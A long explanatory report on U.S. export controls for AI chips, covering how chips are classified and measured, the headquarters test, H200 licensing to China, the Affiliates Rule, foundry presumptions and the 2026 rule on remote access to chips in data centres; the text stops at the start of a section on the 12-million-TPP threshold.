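# U.S. export controls on AI chips and models: the rules, the official guidance and what compliance demands of firms

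## How U.S. export controls reach an AI chip

U.S. export controls on AI require a company to get a U.S. government licence before it sends certain advanced chips, servers that contain them, and some related software and know-how to particular countries or customers. The chips are mostly the large processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. China is the main target of the controls. The current series of rules began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of these chips to China to slow its military modernisation and surveillance programmes. The department has revised the rules repeatedly since, most recently in November 2026.

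U.S. export controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a much older and larger body of rules that covers civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter therefore works through the same sequence of questions for an AI chip as for a laser or a machine tool. This section starts with that sequence because the chip-specific provisions make little sense without it.

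### Who makes the rules

Congress authorised the controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and left nearly all of the detail to the executive branch. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, summarised the Act's aims in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", flexible enough to change with circumstances, and designed to preserve American technological leadership. These aims are hard to meet together, and the rules have tended to fall short on predictability.

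BIS writes the EAR, issues licences and investigates violations. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review licence applications and help shape the rules. Most of the chip rules have been interim final rules, which took effect immediately or within weeks, while BIS was still collecting public comments. Companies objected to this after October 2022. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, its first big revision of the chip rules, BIS responded that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but in the same document it revised the chip thresholds to simplify the calculations.

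The drafting does not always happen at Commerce. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and drafted it, an unusual line for an agency to put in its own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the term that official documents have used for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

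Not every obligation appears in a published rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, BIS may notify a single company that a particular foreign-made item falls under the regulations and needs a licence. BIS may give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

### The questions, in order

*Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to using the regulations, has steps numbered up to 29. Most of them help answer six questions.

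1. Is the item subject to the EAR? If neither the item nor the activity is, the firm has no obligations under the EAR and can stop.
2. What is its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that says which controls apply?
3. Where is it going?
4. Who will receive it?
5. What will they do with it?
6. If the answers so far point to a licence, does a licence exception remove the need for one?

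The first question, whether an item is "subject to the EAR", settles only whether BIS has jurisdiction over it. Almost everything physically in the United States, including office chairs, is subject to the EAR, but almost none of it needs a licence to go to Canada. The law firm Blank Rome, in *The Silicon Curtain*, lists four ways for an item to come under the regulations: it is in the United States; it is of U.S. origin, wherever it is; it is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled U.S. content; or it is foreign-made but is the "direct product" of certain U.S. technology or software. The last two matter most for AI hardware.

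Exporters are responsible for classifying their own products. A firm can ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give, but a firm that misclassifies a product still needs any licence the correct classification requires. The main codes for AI hardware are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Some other codes have ".z" entries for products that also meet the AI-chip thresholds. A server with encryption features, for example, may belong under the .z entry of an encryption code. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are classified as EAR99.

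The firm then checks the destination. For chips, the controls depend on country groups and countries named in the text of the EAR, rather than on the Country Chart, the table used for most products. The most important group is D:5, the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which includes China. The chip rules usually name Macau alongside this group. Since 2023, a headquarters test has also applied. A chip going to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence even if the delivery address is in Frankfurt.

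The questions about user and use apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. A firm has to check its customer against the Entity List, the U.S. list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and against denial orders, which bar named persons from receiving U.S. exports. Licence exceptions, which are standing permissions with conditions, mostly lift restrictions based on the product and the country. They seldom lift restrictions based on the user and never override a denial order. If no exception applies, the firm must get a licence from BIS or not ship. Either way, it must keep records of transactions subject to the EAR for five years.

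### What counts as an export

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The chip rules therefore apply when a data centre in Kuala Lumpur sells its servers to a neighbouring company. Part 734 classifies an export by its destination, not its route, so goods that pass through Singapore on the way to China count as exports to China.

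The fourth kind of movement, a "deemed export," involves no shipment. It occurs when a firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, and it counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A firm can release technology by discussing it with the person or by letting them inspect equipment in a way that reveals it. The rule matters more to chip designers with international engineering teams than to firms that only sell finished hardware, because it does not cover object code (the compiled form of a program) or the physical chip.

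### Why a server built in Taiwan can need a U.S. licence for Malaysia

An AI server that a Taiwanese firm assembles around Taiwanese-made chips and sells to a data centre in Malaysia may never enter the United States, but two rules can still bring it under the EAR.

The foreign direct product rule applies to an item based on how it was made. Its advanced-computing version has two parts, and an item must satisfy both to be covered.

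The first part concerns the product, which must be on the list of advanced chips and computers (3A090, 4A090 or a .z entry) and have one of two links to the United States. Either it is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it is made in a plant that is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of specified U.S. technology or software. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American equipment, so in practice the second link covers nearly every advanced AI chip.

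The second part concerns the destination, which can now be anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced this worldwide reach, and BIS kept the provision when it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), treats its survival as a major development. For a Taiwanese assembler, the customer's country no longer affects whether a server falls under U.S. jurisdiction.

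Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product becomes subject to the EAR when controlled U.S.-origin content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a U.S. part generally counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence or a licence exception to go to the product's final destination.

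Suppose the server sells for $300,000 and contains $90,000 of U.S.-made chips that would need a licence for Malaysia. Controlled content is 30%, and the server is subject to the EAR. If the same chips could go to Malaysia without a licence, controlled content would be zero. A chip made in Taiwan is not U.S.-origin and would not count towards controlled content, so the direct product rule matters more for most AI servers. Some items have no de minimis allowance, and since November 2026 a seller cannot use the allowance if it knows the hardware is for a data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

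The server is therefore subject to the EAR, but that does not by itself mean the sale needs a licence. Before 19 November 2026, a sale to Malaysia would have needed one only if something about the buyer or the use called for it, such as a Chinese parent company. From that date, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS added the requirement on the ground that chips sent to these countries run a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It does not apply if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files certain reports. A Malaysian-owned data centre does not qualify for this exception.

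A firm at the end of a long supply chain may not know what equipment a chip factory used. BIS therefore publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can state that its product would fall under a direct product rule. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns firms not to rely on it alone.

### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on a figure called total processing performance (TPP). BIS set out the formula and the thresholds in the published version of its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

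TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models' computation consists mostly of this step. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers' data sheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, one can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet by the number of bits in each input.

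Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia's data sheet gives a headline figure of 3,958 trillion, but that assumes "sparsity", a pattern of zeros in the data that lets the chip skip half the work. The rule uses the speed for "dense" data, without this shortcut. The later H200 has more memory but the same computing speed, so its TPP is also 15,832. Calculating at 16 bits gives practically the same TPP, because the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long. If the results differ, the rule uses the highest.

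The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon. (Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.) The H100 has about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. These are the thresholds:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
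| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Smaller chips can still be caught by their density. Without that test, a designer could split one restricted processor into several chips that each stay under 4,800, and the buyer could connect them. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a, as the H100 does. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, fall outside both entries if their TPP is below 4,800. A further entry, 3A090.c, covers the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside these processors.

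These controls assume that the exporter knows the chip's specifications, but a contract manufacturer may know them only from its customer. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires a factory or packaging firm to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, unless it can show otherwise in one of several specified ways. The November 2026 rule narrowed those options for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence.

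### What a seller is taken to know

Many of the provisions above apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of something, for instance that a chip will end up with a Chinese-owned company. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines the term broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. The government can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts.

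In Part 732, BIS explains how a firm should act under this standard. A seller who sees nothing suspicious may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it unless another provision expressly requires it. If there is a "red flag", a sign that the goods may be going to a forbidden user or use, the seller must inquire. The sale can go ahead if the inquiry explains the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application.

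BIS's list of red flags had 29 entries in May 2026, one of them suspended. The older ones describe simple situations, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The newer ones can be very technical. One concerns a factory that is making a chip for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, where the product will combine more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. BIS explains that the factory can estimate the count by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the chip's area. This method is designed to overestimate, so if the result is under the limit, the factory doesn't need to go further.

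BIS warns sellers against "self-blinding", or asking few questions in order to avoid bad news. It says this would not protect a company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a salesman's hunch is a problem even if it never reaches the compliance office. BIS states that its guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so a company can follow the guidance carefully and still have to argue later about what it knew.

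Knowledge also matters after the sale. General Prohibition Ten, one of the EAR's ten basic bans, forbids anyone to go ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A request to repair or upgrade a server that probably reached its owner without the required licence is itself a red flag.

### What happens to a licence application

The EAR attach a review policy to each licence requirement, which gives applicants a rough idea of what to expect. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they have a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default and turn down most commercial sales. In case-by-case review, they weigh the customer, the use and the risk of diversion without presuming either outcome, which makes the decision much harder for applicants to predict when they plan.

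In the October 2023 rule, BIS adopted a presumption of approval for chips going outside the D:5 countries and Macau, except to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. It presumed denial for shipments to the D:5 countries and Macau. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but their chance of getting one has changed, which a firm would miss if it read only the licence requirements.

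BIS can approve or deny an application, return it without action, or warn the applicant that it intends to deny it. Approvals often carry conditions, and breaking a condition is itself a violation.

### October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first of the current rules. The rule created the 3A090 and 4A090 entries and restricted AI chips, the computers containing them and items for supercomputers in China. The original 3A090 used both a chip's calculation speed and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips as criteria, and Nvidia soon produced versions for China with slower links.

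On 17 October 2023 BIS released the revision that replaced this test with TPP and performance density. The revision also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia, and introduced the headquarters test. Most of it took effect on 17 November 2023.

In mid-January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, and for the weights (trained numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. How the rule applied to a country would have depended on which of three tiers it was in.

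The first tier consisted of close partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, according to a summary on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' client notes. Companies headquartered in these countries could receive chips there under a licence exception after certifying that they would not pass them on outside the group. The third tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS still presumed it would deny licence applications.

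All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier. BIS presumed approval for exports to each of them up to a national allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip. Small orders fell under an exception and did not count against the allocation. Data-centre operators that accepted security conditions could apply for a separate authorisation with a higher limit.

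BIS had required firms to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Days before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS under the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which confused people trying to follow them. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the rule but kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule and one licence exception for chip manufacturing. In the same document, BIS added the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries, and a new control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

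## What the regulations say: selling chips to China and to Chinese-owned companies

A company needs a U.S. licence to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese customer, wherever the chip is going. Its chance of getting one depends on how powerful the chip is and on whether the customer will use it in China or abroad.

### The headquarters test

Under the October 2022 rules, a Chinese company could still open a subsidiary in Singapore and receive the chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security later cited press reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

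Since 17 November 2023, a Chinese company has not been able to avoid the licence requirement by buying advanced chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Under the headquarters test, the requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the chip is delivered. BIS restated the test in a May 2026 notice. The test covers only advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the related .z entries, so the subsidiary can buy ordinary office laptops without triggering it.

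The test depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a seller has to look past the immediate owner to the company at the top. Suppose a data-centre company in Singapore belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which in turn belongs to a technology group headquartered in Shenzhen. The sale needs a licence, even though the customer and its immediate owner are both outside China.

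The test is harder to apply to other ownership structures. BIS used it repeatedly in its January 2026 rule on chips for China, but didn't define "headquartered" or set a shareholding at which an owner becomes a parent. A seller therefore can't be sure whether the test covers a joint venture that a Chinese and an Emirati company own equally, or a start-up that moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore but left most of its engineers behind. In the November 2026 rule, BIS told data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, as part of complying with the new control on rented computing power. A seller now has a reason to find out about a Chinese investor with a 5% stake, even though such an investor is hardly an ultimate parent.

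The argument for the test is military. BIS wrote in January 2025 that developing advanced AI models requires these chips, and that such models could improve autonomous weapons, the design of weapons of mass destruction, and the speed and accuracy of military decisions. The location of a company's headquarters is a crude proxy for that danger, because the test treats a Chinese online retailer the same as a supplier to the Chinese army. American sellers also lose the retailer's business. But a seller can usually find out who owns a customer, and can rarely find out what the customer's parent does for the army.

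### Case-by-case review for the H200

Under the policy the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted on 15 January 2026, a chip for China can get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its working memory, whether in the same package or beside it. Bandwidth matters because a processor running a large AI model often has to wait for data, so a chip with modest TPP and very fast memory can still be valuable.

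BIS named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The manufacturers' published specifications give these figures, with Nvidia's newer B200 for comparison:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The MI325X fits under the TPP limit by less than 1%, so BIS probably drew the line with that chip in mind.

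The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Taiwanese firm ships an H200 server straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, or if the H200 is going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A Chinese internet company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre at home than for one abroad, and BIS did not explain why.

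The chips had to be routed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

### What the applicant must certify

An applicant must provide nine certifications, or commit to providing them before export. Otherwise BIS goes back to presuming denial. The first certification is fairly easy for an H200 application. Nvidia reports how many H200s it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, gives the chip's main specifications, including its peak power consumption, and explains any change to them since launch.

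The certification on U.S. supply is much more demanding. Nvidia must show that exports to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, including those other than the H200, for use in the United States. It must also certify that production for China will not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips for American users. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H200, produces Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on a closely related process. If American customers are waiting for Blackwell chips, Nvidia needs evidence that H200s for China did not take their place on the production line. This evidence should be easier to provide for H200s already in stock than for new ones.

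BIS also limits the total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau to 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to U.S. customers for use in the United States. The U.S. total runs from the product's first commercial shipment there to the date of the application. For a single model, the limit is half the number of chips shipped in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1,000,000 H200s there, the limit for China and Macau would be 500,000. A chip sold only in China would have a limit of zero, so the slowed-down versions that Nvidia used to design for the Chinese market cannot qualify unless Nvidia also sells them in the United States.

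Nvidia must certify that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No company on the Entity List may take part in the deal or get remote access to the chips. Nvidia cannot directly see who logs in to a server in China, so it depends on the buyer for much of this information. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers, and Nvidia must describe the site's physical security to BIS.

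If the buyer rents out computing power, Nvidia must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or who have an ultimate parent there. For a Chinese cloud provider, that could be nearly its whole customer list. The provider must not give an Entity List company or a military user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. It also must not pass on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, the restriction on weights would stop the provider from publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Chinese developers often release models this way, and BIS did not address the point in the rule.

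Finally, an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. It may test a sample it chooses from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that used that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they appoint another.

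BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or roughly 17 minutes per application. The time estimate is hard to believe, because each application must include national sales figures and evidence about factory capacity and a foreign customer's security arrangements.

The H200 can meet all of these conditions, at least on paper, but that only qualifies an application for case-by-case review. Officials still decide whether to approve it, and their superiors can influence how quickly they decide. According to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

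BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It argued that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Opponents wanted to deny Chinese laboratories the computing power altogether, and a limit of half the American volume still allows a great deal of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the sales, had argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The underlying disagreement is over whether Chinese developers without Nvidia's chips would fall behind, or would buy Chinese chips and help those manufacturers catch up.

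### What reached China

Hardly any H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the United States had licensed a broader group of buyers but that deliveries remained negligible. Beijing was also blocking imports, so U.S. licensing was only part of the problem.

China then began granting its own import licences, also case by case. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the first chips reached ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, another large internet company, in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understood that each company had a U.S.-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. They were meant to go to Hong Kong, which lacked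 the electricity to run them. U.S. export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips there can still qualify under the January rule.

Sales then rose quickly and stopped. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, put Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Those sales were data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

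BIS had released its November rule the day before. BIS did not list the January review policy among the main changes in the summary, so the halt does not by itself mean that an exporter can no longer apply.

These events give the substitution argument limited support. James judged that the H200 had come too late because Chinese-made chips had already taken over the market. But Beijing had been keeping the H200 out while Chinese chipmakers gained customers, so American controls can't account for the whole shift. The $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter also suggests that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips when both governments let them buy.

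### The Affiliates Rule and what happened on 9 November 2026

The headquarters test applies to a narrow set of products. The Entity List can restrict goods that are much more ordinary, but only for the organisations that BIS names, so a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule.

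The rule automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Both direct and indirect holdings counted, and sellers had to add together the stakes of different listed owners, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). If one listed company held 30% of a customer and another held 25%, the restrictions applied because the total was 55%.

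The restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned 60% of company X, and X owned 50% of company Y, both X and Y were restricted. X was restricted because of its owner, and Y because X owned half of it, even though the listed company's indirect stake in Y was only 30% (60% × 50%). A seller that checked only Y's direct shareholders for listed companies would have missed this.

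The rule was in force for less than six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. BIS estimated that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications. Under the 2025 notice, the rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but on 5 November BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

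BIS gave no reason in the notice, but the timing suggests a link to the trade negotiations with China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two governments. In the same week, the Chinese commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November, citing the latest round of talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

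So in December 2026, a customer does not fall under the Entity List merely because a listed company owns half of it. The seller still has to check that the customer is not on the list itself and is not buying for a listed parent. The suspension makes less difference for AI chips than for cables, cooling equipment, ordinary servers and other products below the AI-chip thresholds, because a subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent already needs a licence for AI chips under the headquarters test.

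If the rule returns in January, it could also affect H200 sales. An applicant has to certify that no party to the deal is subject to Entity List restrictions, and a Chinese buyer that is half-owned by listed companies would then fail that condition. A firm that deletes its ownership data now may have to collect it again within weeks. Critics of the rule object mainly that sellers must trace shareholders through countries where company records are poor, and may turn away harmless customers when they can't. Supporters respond that without some ownership rule, a listed company can get around its listing by registering a new subsidiary.

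### Chips that a factory must presume are restricted

A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and a packaging firm assembles the pieces of silicon into finished chips and tests them. A designer can give either of them false performance figures, and the designer's contract with the foundry may forbid the foundry from inspecting the design closely enough to find out.

Even an estimate of the transistor count may mislead the foundry. Suppose its process fits 130 million transistors into a square millimetre and the die measures 200 square millimetres. The die then has 26 billion transistors, well below the 50 billion in BIS's older red flag. If the designer has another firm put two of these dies into one package, the finished chip has 52 billion. BIS also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 thresholds.

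BIS therefore introduced the 3A090.a presumption in January 2025. The presumption covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, which takes in many processors for phones and cars. A foundry or packaging firm has to treat such a chip as it would treat an H100 unless it can overcome the presumption. The 2025 rule gave it three ways to do so:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Authorized designers are companies from Taiwan and certain partner countries, without a D:5 or Macau parent, whose details the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. Under the 2025 text, a designer that relies on this status after 13 April 2026 must also have applied for approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the application.
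2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging firms does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation gives no new figure for 2028.)

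The November 2026 rule took the two attestation routes away from many designers, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. A foundry can no longer use either attestation if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The only remaining route for these designers is approved or authorized status.

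That leaves a Chinese-owned designer with almost no way to avoid having its chips treated as restricted. BIS does not accept applications for approved status from companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and the definition of an authorized designer also excludes them. Before November, a Taiwanese foundry making a phone processor with 15 billion transistors for such a company could have packaged the chip, attested to the transistor count and shipped it without an AI-chip licence. Now the foundry has to treat the processor as a restricted data-centre chip, even if everyone involved knows it is not one.

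A Singaporean designer with no Chinese owners is in a better position because it can apply for approval. BIS considers its compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion, among other things. An established company may pass this review without much trouble, but a start-up has little compliance record to show.

BIS defended the narrower routes as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Its concern was that a Chinese investor could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split a design into parts that each stay below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The concern has some basis, because BIS had already reported persistent attempts to evade the chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

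Some of the burden falls on manufacturers in allied countries. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the attestation routes. 이 reported concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and on South Korean packaging firms. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean. They are still approved, but their attestation of a transistor count no longer helps a customer from Singapore or Malaysia.

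## What the regulations say: renting computing power to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia could rent the same chips there without one. A Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent would buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and sell access over the internet. Engineers in Shanghai could then train a model on them. The headquarters test didn't cover this arrangement because the buyer was Malaysian and the chips never left Malaysia.

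### Why renting fell outside the rules

The gap came from BIS's reading of its regulations. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A cloud customer sends in data and instructions and receives results, but no controlled item. BIS reasoned similarly that a company that let foreigners use a program on its American server did not export the program, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

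None of today's AI chip controls existed in 2009. By 2026, companies were running businesses that relied on a gap in the rules on renting out computing power. One is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. U.S. officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Such diversion would have been illegal under the old rules too.

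Some members of Congress thought BIS needed new powers to deal with renting. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the controls to remote access, and the House passed it. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would fill a perceived gap in BIS's authority by letting it regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet.

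Without waiting for the bill to become law, BIS added a new section, 744.24, to the EAR in its November 2026 rule. The section avoids the question of whether BIS has authority over rentals by controlling the chips instead. BIS could already require a licence to send a chip abroad, and it now also asks whom the data centre will serve with that chip.

### Who wrote the rule

Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was completing the rule, which could help the department push back against criticism. But when the rule came out on 16 November, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes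 a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The press release gave no reason for the arrangement. The timing was delicate. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and President Trump left that day for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The rule lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions, so a company that is unsure what a phrase means has to ask an agency that says it did not write the text.

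### Who needs a licence

Under section 744.24, a seller needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. This includes Russian companies as well as Chinese ones. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The section covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of 3A090 chips, 4A090 computers and the related .z products, along with associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c).

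The new section applies wherever abroad the data centre is located. It covers, for example, a data centre in Norway that rents enough chips to a Beijing company. A data centre in Beijing already needed a licence for its chips before the new section. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes the control as one on data centres in countries under arms embargo.

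Data centres in the United States seem to be in a different position. When Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, the sale is not an export or reexport. It is also not an in-country transfer, which by definition takes place within a foreign country. As worded, section 744.24 therefore does not stop the data centre from renting those chips to a Chinese company.

BIS reviews applications case by case when a Chinese company would rent H200s abroad, but still presumes denial when the chips would go to the company's foreign subsidiary. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting H200s abroad than of owning them there. BIS may treat the two differently because a provider can cut off a renter in minutes, while a chip the company owns is hard to take back.

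### Counting to 12 million

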